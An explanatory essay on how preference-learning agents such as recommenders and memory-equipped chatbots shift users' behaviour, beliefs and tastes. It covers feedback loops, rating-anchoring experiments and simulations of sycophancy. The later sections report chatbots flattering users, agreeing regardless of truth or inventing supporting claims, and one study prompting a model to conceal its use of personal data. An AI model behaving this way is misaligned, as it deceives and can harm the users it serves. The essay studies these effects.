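# How software agents that learn a user's preferences change the user

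## What the agent knows about the user, and what can change

Many everyday programs adapt to their users. A recommender system picks the videos, news stories or products that someone sees. A fitness tracker times its reminders to its wearer's habits, and a chatbot fits its answers to what it has stored from earlier conversations. Each program keeps an estimate of what its user wants, called a user model, and revises it as new evidence comes in. Personalisation means adapting what the program shows or says to that model.

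Users also learn from the program, forming beliefs about the world from what it shows them and finding out which kinds of content they enjoy. After a year of recommendations, a person's beliefs and tastes may differ from the program's first estimate, and the program may have contributed to the change. Any account of how this happens has to distinguish changes in what someone does, what they believe and what they want.

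### The agent and its cycle

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, define an intelligent software agent as a program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that achieve its goals, and updates the model with information it acquires. In the cases they study, the environment includes a human user, and the agent achieves its goals only if that user clicks, buys, keeps playing or takes some exercise. An agent doesn't need a mind to have a goal in this sense. A designer chooses a quantity to maximise, such as the share of recommendations that users click on, and the program selects whatever its model predicts will increase that quantity. It may do so by rules of thumb learned through trial and error, without working out the consequences of each option.

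The agent and the user interact in a repeating cycle. The agent offers some options, such as a few videos in a certain order with certain images, and the user picks one or leaves. That choice determines the agent's reward and gives it evidence about the user, which it uses to update its model before the next offer. For example, if a new visitor clicks on a video about bicycle repair, the recommender gets a reward for the click, raises its estimate that this person will click on repair videos, and shows more of them next time.

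A click like this is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the agent treats as a sign of preference although the user did not offer it as one. Star ratings and questionnaires are explicit feedback. Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, a handbook chapter on systems that adapt to their users, explains that designers rely on implicit feedback because people dislike stopping to rate things, while actions they would perform anyway take no extra effort. But such actions are hard to interpret. If a web page stays open for four minutes, that alone does not show which parts of it the user read, if any. Some designers therefore change what the user sees to make behaviour easier to interpret, for instance by putting a single news story on each page even where readers would be better off with several.

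### From stereotypes to stored memories

User models are older than the web. Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. She classified user models by whether they describe a typical user or an individual, whether the user supplies the information or the system infers it, and whether they hold short-lived facts (the current topic) or lasting ones (a person's level of knowledge). Grundy inferred lasting models of individual users.

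Grundy filled in a new user's model from stereotypes, which were bundles of traits that tend to occur together. Each entry in a stereotype had an attribute, a value and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The "sports person" stereotype, for example, put the taste for thrills at 5 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a rating of 700, and the taste for romance at −5, with a rating of 500. Where two stereotypes disagreed about a trait on such a scale, Grundy took an average weighted by the ratings. The user's model also recorded the reasons for each entry, so that Grundy could trace a mistake to its source.

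Rich printed a session in which Grundy corrected a wrong inference about a user. The user, who had described himself as "jewish", among other words, turned down a book about a girl who becomes a nun and leaves shortly before her final vows. Grundy then checked its reasons for suggesting the book, starting with the least certain. It asked about the depth of the characters, the amount of romance and the book's politics, and he said no to each. His answer to the fourth question showed that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God. Grundy had inferred that interest from his description of himself, and it revised the entry. Rich also noticed that early inferences ended up with more influence than later ones because they determined which questions and observations came next, even though no rule gave them priority.

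Later commercial systems dropped the hand-written stereotypes and compared customers' behaviour instead. Jameson's example is Amazon, which in 2005 used a customer's purchases, ratings and statements about what they already owned to build a set of products the customer valued. It then recommended related products by collaborative filtering, a technique that predicts a person's choices from those of people who have behaved similarly.

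Assistants in 2026 keep much of their user model in ordinary sentences. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats, and the 2026 version relies on it. The resulting memory covers instructions about how to reply, constraints the user has stated ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, such as an interest in local options because the user lives near San Francisco. It also updates as time passes, so that an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

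According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, its assistant Claude saves separate topics during the conversation, covering the user's role and projects, the people in their life, and how they like to communicate. By default it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar matters. Claude users can open, edit or delete each topic, and users of ChatGPT can correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them.

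An agent can use what it knows about a user without disclosing it. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalised language models affect people over time. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's messages, included a summary of past conversations or the user's survey answers. It told the model to tailor its replies to this material and not to state directly that it had access to it.

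### How the user chooses

To describe the other side of the cycle, Burr and his co-authors borrow the expected-utility rule from decision theory:

a∗ = argmax over a in A of Σ P(s′ | a, s) U(a, s′)

Here A is the set of actions open to the user, a is one of them, s is the present situation, and s′ is a situation that might result. P(s′ | a, s) is the user's own estimate of the probability that doing a in situation s will lead to s′. U(a, s′) is the value the user puts on that result. Each action's total is the sum (Σ) of probability times value over every possible result, and a∗ is the action with the highest total (argmax).

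Suppose a viewer is choosing between a documentary and a comedy clip. She thinks the documentary is as likely to be absorbing as dull, and she values an absorbing one at 10 and a dull one at 0, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The comedy clip has a 0.9 chance of being funny, which she values at 4, and is otherwise worth 0 to her, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. She picks the documentary.

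Burr and colleagues accept that hardly anyone does this calculation in front of a screen. They treat both users and agents as boundedly rational, meaning that they have limited time, memory and information and so rely on shortcuts. The formula is useful because it separates beliefs (P) from values (U). A preference, meaning a ranking of options, depends on both. Our viewer prefers the documentary because of how likely she thinks it is to be good and how much a good one is worth to her.

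The same rule describes the agent. For a recommender that maximises clicks, the actions are the videos it could show and the results are a click, worth 1, or no click, worth 0, so the expected utility of showing a video is the probability of a click. An advertising system multiplies that probability by a price. An advertisement that pays $2 per click and has a 1% chance of getting one brings in 2 cents per showing on average. One that pays 50 cents and has a 6% chance brings in 3 cents, so the system shows that one. The user model supplies these probabilities, so updating it changes the agent's P. The designer keeps the agent's U fixed, but the user's P and U can both change.

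### Where an influence can act

Burr and colleagues classify an agent's possible influences on a user by the part of the formula involved. A first-order effect influences a single choice, given the user's existing beliefs and utilities. A second-order effect is a lasting change in those beliefs or utilities caused by repeated interaction.

| Influence | Order | What it acts on | Everyday example |
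|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | First | The set of available actions, A | A promotional video that the viewer cannot skip |
| Deception | First | The user's estimate of what an action will bring | A headline that promises a story the page does not contain |
| Trading | First | The options and payoffs on offer | A shop that finds a customer a good deal and profits from the sale |
| Nudging | First | The shortcuts the user takes in place of a full comparison | An order form with the dearer subscription already ticked |
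| Belief change | Second | P | A reader who, after months of crime stories, expects more burglaries than before |
| Utility change | Second | U | A player who comes to crave a game's daily reward |

Trading and nudging are both forms of persuasion, which in this scheme covers any influence that involves neither coercion nor deception. In a trade, the agent estimates the user's utility without adopting it as its own goal. For example, a news site may offer readers the articles they value most because those articles attract visits. Readers benefit as long as what they value also attracts visits. A nudge does not change the payoffs, and it can leave the user better or worse off. A tracker nudges its wearer when it prompts them to take a walk, and a site nudges its users when it uses social pressure to get a story shared.

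Some cases are hard to classify. Burr and colleagues mention a German antitrust case about Facebook, which partly concerned whether the company had used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on personal data. Users could refuse, but they would then be cut off from their friends. Whether that counts as coercion depends on whether leaving was a real option, which we cannot determine from the formula because the set A has to be specified beforehand.

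Deception and belief change also overlap, since a misleading headline works by creating a false belief. They differ mostly in how long that belief lasts. A reader who clicks, finds nothing and feels cheated has lost a minute, but her wider view of the world hasn't changed. If she never opens the page and goes on believing the headline, the effect becomes second-order. Nobody has to intend such effects. They can occur because people learn too, and the cycle may amplify small effects as it repeats.

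### One click, three explanations

A month later the same viewer picks the comedy clip. She may have sat through several dull documentaries and now give the next one only a 0.3 chance of being absorbing, which lowers its expected utility to 0.3 × 10 = 3, below the comedy's 3.6. In that case only her beliefs have changed. Or she may still give it a 0.5 chance but care less for documentaries, so that an absorbing one is now worth only 6 to her. Its expected utility is again 3 (0.5 × 6), but this time her utilities have changed. Or she may not have changed at all, and the recommender may have stopped showing her the documentary.

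These explanations differ in what would lead her to choose a documentary again. A convincing review might be enough if her beliefs had changed, but it would do little if her tastes had. If only the menu had changed, putting the documentary back on it would be enough. In every case, the log records a click on a comedy, and an agent that learns only from clicks will raise its estimate of her taste for comedy.

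Economists have met the same difficulty. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) points out that the choices people make on partial information may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers had commonly dealt with this by assuming that people hold expectations of a particular sort. Manski advised measuring expectations instead, by asking people for their subjective probabilities. A recommender could similarly ask viewers how likely they think they are to enjoy a video, but it would then lose the advantage that made implicit feedback attractive, which is that it is easy to collect.

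An agent that knows a user's beliefs still can't be sure what the user wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. People may not answer honestly, and the wording of a question can sway them. Choices are also hard to interpret. The paper cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observation alone can't establish both what a person wants and how rational they are without normative assumptions. For example, someone who loves comedy and always acts on it will click on exactly the same videos as someone who hates comedy and always acts against their own wishes. We dismiss the second description because we assume that people are not like that, and no number of clicks could rule it out without such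 an assumption. Milder cases are harder to dismiss, such as a person who keeps watching clips late at night and wishes they had gone to bed. For this reason, Burr and colleagues doubt that an agent trained on clicks learns what its users really want.

Richer data reduce the problem but don't remove it. Google's assistant Gemini can draw on a user's email, photos, YouTube and searches. Google's announcement of the feature, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. The record of what he did is accurate, but Gemini has inferred the wrong value from it. If his son takes up swimming, he will go to the pool instead, but Gemini will still suggest golf holidays. Woodward's remedy is for the user to tell Gemini "I don't like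 golf", which works for users who notice the mistake.

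## How an estimate of the user can make itself true

The father at the golf course can correct Gemini because he knows that he doesn't like golf. Other mistakes are harder to notice, because the agent's own choices produce evidence for them. Someone may click on a few cookery videos only because the agent has filled most of the screen with them, and the agent then raises its estimate of their interest in cookery.

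The agent's estimate of a user's preferences determines what the user sees and how often. This shapes the user's choices, which the agent then treats as confirmation of its estimate. This feedback loop can make the agent's model drift while the user stays the same, so that the estimate fits the click log but misdescribes the person. It can also shift the user's taste toward what they are shown, so that an estimate that was wrong at first becomes right.

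The video rental chain Blockbuster once tested a system, Take10, that had very little to interrupt such a loop. *Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999), a review of shopping agents, reports that Take10 recommended ten films based on a customer's past rentals. It never collected customers' opinions of the films they had watched, and it made no allowance for families who shared a card. Customers did not take to it, and Blockbuster withdrew it.

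### A worked example

In a made-up example, a user clicks on 55% of the videos the agent shows about topic A and 45% of those about topic B. The agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for A and shows A in that proportion. After each round it resets the estimate to A's share of all the clicks.

Suppose that a round consists of 1,000 videos. In the first round the agent shows 500 of each topic and gets 275 clicks on A and 225 on B, so A's share is 0.55. In the second it shows 550 videos about A and 450 about B. The user clicks at the same rates as before, but A's share of the clicks is now 0.60. The agent has counted its own decision to show more of A as evidence that the user likes A. If p is the estimate, each round multiplies the odds on A by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9:

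p(next) / (1 − p(next)) = (11/9) × p / (1 − p)

After ten rounds the odds are about 7.4 to 1 and the estimate is 0.88, although the user's taste has not changed at all.

Now suppose that the user's taste also changes. After each round, the user's chance of clicking on A moves 5% of the way towards the proportion of A among the items the agent just showed. The chance for B is always one minus the chance for A.

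| Rounds completed | Estimate, if taste is fixed | Estimate, if taste moves | Taste for A, if it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two estimates are almost identical for the first five rounds, so they can't show which kind of user the agent has. Clicks per showing would, because after ten rounds the first user still clicks on 55% of the videos about A, while the second clicks on 62%. The agent's overall click rate rises from 50% to about 54% with the first user and to about 60% with the second, so an agent rewarded for clicks does better when the user changes.

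Using clicks per showing would also have kept the first estimate correct. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), a review of how recommenders distort their own data, describes a general form of this correction called inverse propensity scoring, which divides each observation by the probability of observing it. When the agent shows A 88% of the time, 1,000 videos produce 484 clicks on A and 54 on B. Dividing 484 by 0.88 gives 550, and dividing 54 by 0.12 gives 450, which restores the true ratio. The method requires a record of what the agent showed, and the agent must keep showing B some of the time.

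For the second user, the correction would return 0.62, which accurately measures a taste that the agent helped to create. Better statistics alone would not reveal where that taste came from.

### When only the model drifts

Real agents choose among thousands of items and learn from many people at once. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed, so any drift had to come from the feedback loop. Ten new items arrived at every step. Each item had a fixed value for each user, who could judge about 98% of that value in advance.

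At every step, each user picked one item they had not had before. They chose the item with the highest score, which was its known value multiplied by a weight for its place in the list. The weight for place n was n^−0.8, which roughly matches how click rates fall down a page. For a user to pick the second item over the first, it had to be worth 1.7 times as much to them, and the tenth item had to be worth 6.3 times as much as the first.

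The simulation compared four common kinds of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item tags to the user, one followed the choices of the user's social contacts, and one used matrix factorisation, a type of collaborative filtering that infers hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's behaviour. There were also two baselines, a random list and an ideal list that ranked items by their true value to the user. In the first condition, each recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the second, it retrained at every step after the tenth, using data that its own earlier lists had shaped.

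Chaney and her co-authors then paired each user with the person the recommender treated as most similar. They measured each pair's overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items both people have used divided by the number either has used. Two people who have each watched ten films, with five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33.

When the recommenders trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal lists, and the difference then faded. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing for every recommender except the random one, but users did not get correspondingly more value from their choices. Users who got less value generally had more overlap with their partners. The users who lost value were those whose tastes the model captured badly and who chose items near the top of the list when something further down would have suited them better.

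The amount of drift depends on how the simulated users behave. They take exactly one item at each step, however poor the list, and they cannot leave. But they also never tire of similar items, and Chaney and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a varied collection were worth more than a uniform one.

This drift also biases a standard test of recommenders, in which researchers hide part of a log and check how well a program predicts it. If an earlier recommender decided what users saw, the test favours programs that resemble that recommender. Many researchers use public ratings from MovieLens, a film site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, so methods of that type probably look better on its data than they are. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data to correct for this bias raised the value users received and reduced the excess overlap.

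### When the user's interest moves too

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied users whose interests change. They used "filter bubble" for the limited selection a recommender shows and "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest. To isolate the echo chamber effect, they considered an agent that shows the same item over and over.

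Let μ(t) be the user's interest in the item at step t, with negative values meaning dislike. At each step, μ(t) changes by a random amount whose distribution depends on its current value. Interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from its starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later comes back. It is strongly degenerate if that distance eventually stays above any limit.

The first theorem shows that weak degeneracy occurs with probability 1 under two conditions, plus a technical one about continuity. Interest must always have a chance of rising when it is above some threshold, and a chance of falling when it is below that threshold. The second theorem adds that no single step can exceed a fixed size, and that the average step must be greater than some positive number ε when interest is high enough and less than −ε when interest is low enough. Interest then goes to plus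 or minus infinity with probability 1.

Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild. That is fair for the first theorem, but conditions this mild make weak degeneracy a poor warning sign, because an interest that wanders at random with no reinforcement would also meet them. The second theorem makes a substantial assumption about people: once someone likes a thing enough, each further exposure will always increase their liking by at least a fixed amount on average.

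Boredom would break that assumption. The paper includes a simpler case in which the next level of interest is (1 + k)μ(t) + b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts at the one value where it stays constant. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. For someone with k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, for example, it settles at 2, however often the agent shows the item. The model does not specify which value of k describes a given person and topic. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers would need a good proxy for interest to find out, because they cannot observe it directly.

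The result also holds for tastes with an upper and lower limit, such as a probability of clicking. Degeneration then means approaching one of the limits. If the rounds in the worked example continued, the moving taste and the estimate of it would both approach 1.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a simulation to find out which agents speed the process up. The agent showed five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small amount particular to that item, and the lack of a click moved it by the same amount the other way. An agent that knew the user's current interests perfectly, and always showed the five strongest, changed them faster than two standard learning methods that sometimes try other items. Random selection was the slowest. The fastest of all was an agent that ranked items by how much a click would raise interest. (The paper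 applies its second theorem to every item in this simulation. But about half of the items had a negative step, so that a click lowered interest in them, and for those the theorem's conditions fail.)

More accurate prediction therefore sped up the change. Adding some noise to the perfectly informed agent sped it up further, because random choices turned up items with a stronger effect on the user. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it down. A supply of new items was a more dependable remedy, because the agent never had to show any one item indefinitely. In the worst case, the pool has to grow at least in proportion to time, which is easier with videos than with topics. A site may receive new videos every minute, but if a person's interest attaches to the whole category, as the model allows, a new crime series doesn't count as a new item.

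The model treats items as independent of one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, which relies on connections between items and between users. Jiang and colleagues list the same limitation themselves. A model from Facebook (2021) also makes the central assumption, which still needs testing. In that model, users are slightly inclined to raise their preference for recommendations that already suit them and to lower it for the rest. Both models show what follows if people's preferences change in this way.

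### Lanier's argument about users who fit themselves to the model

In these simulations the user responds to items and never thinks about the agent. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, argued in his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation* that people's beliefs about the agent cause the harm. He was writing about products such as Apple's Newton, a handheld organiser, and Microsoft's Bob, a home-computer program with a personality. One of his objections resembles the loop above. He argued that an agent's model of someone's interests is a cartoon, and that the model reinforces itself because the person then sees a cartoon version of the world through it. An interest in Balinese ritual becomes an interest in travel, and then in a travel game show.

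His main argument has five steps:

1. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. The person starts to think of the program as being like a person.
3. They then start to think of themselves as being like the program.
4. They limit themselves to the categories and procedures that the program contains, without realising what they have lost.
5. If the program is an agent, it contains a model of the person, so they limit their own behaviour to what fits that model.

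In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter essay for *Wired*, Lanier compared this to people who arrange their finances to suit the crude databases that calculate credit ratings. He asked readers to imagine the same influence on their taste in books, surgeons and blind dates.

The steps are not equally well supported. Experiments on displayed ratings, discussed below, support the first, since people gave less weight to a system that the researchers described as unfinished. For the second, West and her co-authors cite work by Reeves and Nass showing that people tend to treat computers much as they treat one another. Lanier defends the third only as "unavoidable psychological algebra", and it doesn't follow from the second, because someone can think better of a machine without thinking less of themselves. The credit-rating example doesn't need the third step, because borrowers adapt to the database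 to get something it controls, and they can do so while despising it.

The last two steps depend on how people use the agent. Drawing partly on Lanier's essay, Jameson argues in *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing* (2009) that a recommender narrows a person's experience if they rely on it heavily and have few other ways to find things. It may well broaden their experience at first and narrow it later. Some narrowing is welcome, as when a spam filter hides offers nobody wants to learn about.

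If people could see and change what the agent assumed about them, Lanier writes, "Of course that would satisfy me!" He adds that the program would then no longer be an agent, because he thinks a program becomes one only when its user gives up responsibility for understanding it. Assistants in 2026 do not fit that division well, because ChatGPT and Claude let people correct what they have stored but still determine what to save and when to use it.

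The harm does not depend entirely on the user's attitude. In the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, the loop distorts what users choose even though none of them defers to the system. Editing the profile would help there too, provided that the user can understand it and notices the error. The hidden dimensions of a matrix factorisation are harder to correct than a sentence such as "likes golf".

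### Judging with the estimate in view

Lanier's exception requires the agent to show users its picture of them. A series of experiments suggests that seeing even one number from that picture can change a person's judgment. In an early one, *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked people to rate films they had rated before. Without a prediction, people largely repeated their old ratings. When they saw a "prediction" one point higher or lower than the old rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. They were rating the films from memory, so uncertain memories could account for the shift.

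Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) removed that explanation in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* by collecting ratings straight after viewing. An earlier workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, contains the detailed results. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them first saw a system rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had made up.

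| When viewers saw the system's rating | Mean rating after seeing 1.5 | Mean rating after seeing 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Viewers who saw no system rating gave the episode 3.22 on average. The system rating had about the same effect whether it appeared before or after the episode, so it may not have changed how much viewers enjoyed watching. More likely, it influenced them when they turned their experience into a score. The difference in the last row was too small to be statistically significant, which is the evidence for Lanier's first step.

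The second experiment used a real recommender. Its 197 participants each watched a show they had not seen before, after the researchers had raised the system's predicted rating by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5, left it unchanged or hidden it. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the original prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. They were 0.13 above it when the unaltered prediction was shown and 0.14 above it when no prediction was shown, so seeing a prediction changed people's ratings only when it had been altered.

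In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, with predictions that the researchers had shifted by −1.5 to +1.5 stars. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star of error, and the relationship was roughly linear. The correlation between the error and the person's rating varied widely between people, from −0.27 to 0.87, with a mean of 0.37. The later review by Adomavicius and colleagues gives 0.35 as a general figure, but the same calculation yields only about 0.23 for the first television experiment and 0.17 for the second.

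An effect of this size hides part of the agent's error but doesn't make the error grow. Suppose an agent predicts 4 stars for a show that a viewer would otherwise give 3. If her rating shifts by 0.35 stars for each star of error in the prediction, she reports 3.35, so the agent appears to be off by 0.65 stars when it is really off by 1. If the agent then changed its estimate to 3.35 and she rated the show again from scratch, she would give it about 3.12. The estimate would get closer to her own opinion each round, whereas in the exposure loop it moved further away.

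In later experiments with digital songs, the same four researchers found that raising the displayed rating by one star increased the price people were willing to pay by almost 20%, even after they had listened to a sample. Because participants were spending money, the effect is harder to dismiss as careless use of the rating scale. Average ratings from other users shifted opinions about as much as personal predictions did. None of seven display designs removed the effect, though graphics weakened it. But when people saw a list of recommended items without numbers, their later ratings showed no detectable bias. Feeds that recommend items without displaying a score therefore probably avoid this influence, but they are still subject to the loop between exposure and clicks.

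### Choices after the agent has gone

All these measurements took place within minutes, and a person's rating can shift without their taste changing. When Adomavicius and colleagues wrote their review, researchers had done little to find out whether the bias lasts for a day, a week or a month.

There is some evidence that an agent or shop can also have a lasting influence on what buyers pay attention to. West and colleagues argue that people often work out what they want while they are choosing, so a system that asks for their preferences may be helping to construct them. They describe an experiment by Lynch and Ariely with online wine shops. Buyers were most sensitive to price when prices were easy to compare and information about quality was hard to use. When the shop made quality easy to judge, buyers cared less about price and later reported being happier with the wine they had bought.

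Recommendation agents can do the same through the product features they include. In a controlled shopping experiment, a feature mattered more in people's purchase decisions when the agent included it, other things being equal. The effect could carry over to later choices made without an agent. If an agent for buying laptops includes weight but leaves out repairability, its user may keep comparing laptops by weight in an ordinary shop.

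## Changes in what users believe

The shopper whose agent left out repairability may also wrongly conclude that laptops hardly differ in how easy they are to fix, if nothing she saw mentioned repairs. Everything the agent told her was true, but she treated the information it selected as a fair sample.

For a belief to change in this way, the agent must select evidence using its model of the user, so the evidence depends on what she already thinks or likes. The user must then treat that evidence as though it had reached her independently of her views. Burr and colleagues describe both conditions in recommender systems. The agent shows the user items it predicts she will click on, and she processes them as if they were a representative sample of everything available. She may take one opinion for the consensus because she has rarely seen competing ones.

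The user makes the same mistake about the world that the agent made about her in the exposure loop. The agent could correct its mistake from its records, but the user can't correct hers because she doesn't know what the agent left out.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

A chatbot can match the evidence it selects to a user's views more closely than a recommender does, because the user tells it those views and it writes each reply to fit them. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a sampling problem and work out how it affects a user who reasons perfectly.

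Let d₀ be what the user has seen so far, and p(h | d₀) the probability she gives to a hypothesis h. She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*, which she draws from her beliefs, so that she names a hypothesis she thinks 60% likely 60% of the time. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and replies with an example, d₁, drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws d₁ from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if h\* were true. The user assumes that the chatbot is unbiased and applies Bayes' rule:

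p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses h′. To get her average belief after one exchange, we multiply this expression by the probability that the chatbot produces d₁, and add up the results for every possible d₁. The chatbot draws d₁ from h\*, and the user draws h\* from her beliefs, so the probability of d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀). That is the same sum as the denominator. The two cancel, which leaves

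Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

where the sum now runs over d₁. On average, her belief after the exchange is what it was before.

For example, suppose a user gives explanation A a probability of 0.6 and explanation B 0.4. Examples are of type x 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true, and otherwise of type y. The sycophantic chatbot produces x with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Seeing x raises her belief in A to 0.48/0.56, or 0.86, and seeing y lowers it to 0.12/0.44, or 0.27. Her average belief in A after seeing an example is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27, or 0.60, the same as before.

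Each user's belief has still shifted, and further exchanges will make her surer of one explanation or the other. Since the average belief can't change, about 60 out of 100 such users will end up almost certain of A and about 40 almost certain of B, regardless of which is true. With an unbiased chatbot, all 100 would approach the truth. Even users who reason without bias can go wrong if they are mistaken about where the examples come from, and they have no reason to be suspicious, because the examples arrive exactly as often as their own beliefs predict.

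Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also fits narrower rules, such as "increases by 2". The five groups of participants differed only in the instructions given to the chatbot.

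| What the chatbot's instructions told it to do | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that obey the rule but break the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit both the rule and the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no guidance on choosing sequences (the default) | 5.9% |

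Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Between the first round and the last, it rose by an average of 9.5 points among people who saw confirming sequences and by 5.4 points among those who used the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points among those who saw disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 points among those who saw random ones. Most people in the random group therefore learned that their first guess was wrong, even though they didn't find the rule. People who saw confirming sequences and never found the rule became 10.5 points more confident.

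The gap between the random and default groups is large, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison in advance. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group that saw confirming sequences. Dropout could not explain the gap, because even if a fifth of the random group had left and would all have failed, about 24% would still have found the rule. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming groups was not statistically significant. Contradicting the user's guess is a poor substitute for a fair sample, since the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increasing even numbers".

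The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake. Beliefs about politics or one's own life start out stronger, which might make them harder to change. But developers train chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence on these subjects, so the chatbots may also agree with users more readily.

### False certainty over a long conversation

Some chatbot users have become certain of outlandish things over weeks of conversation. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of what is often called "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiraling". *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations to test whether sycophancy alone could produce such certainty.

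The conversation is about a single question with two answers, such as whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. In the simulation they are safe, and the user starts out thinking each answer equally likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn from her current beliefs.
2. The chatbot samples two pieces of evidence. Each points to "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
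3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each message multiplies or divides her odds on an answer by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of it once she has received 12 more messages for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. For comparison, they cite a measurement of π between 50% and 70% for several leading models.

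With an impartial chatbot, almost no users became sure of the false answer. The share who did was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the evidence has no influence and the user's first opinion decides the outcome. The chatbot agrees with whatever the user says, without aiming to persuade her of either answer. She grows more confident and is then more likely to say the same thing in the next round. A chatbot that made random claims at the same rate, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users.

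Chandra and colleagues then tried a sycophantic chatbot that could only report true evidence. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and each piece of evidence supports her with probability 0.4. If the chatbot has two pieces to choose from, at least one will support her in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would give her supporting evidence in 40% of rounds, and a sycophantic one that can invent evidence would do so in every round. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence therefore makes false certainty less common, but the user still receives more support for her mistake than the facts warrant.

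Warning the user also helps. In another version, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates π from its behaviour while learning about vaccines. False certainty is much rarer in this version, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 it is still more common than with an impartial chatbot. In that range, the chatbot may agree with her because it is flattering her or because she is right, and it is impartial often enough to deserve some trust. When π is higher, she soon notices that the chatbot agrees with everything and stops relying on it.

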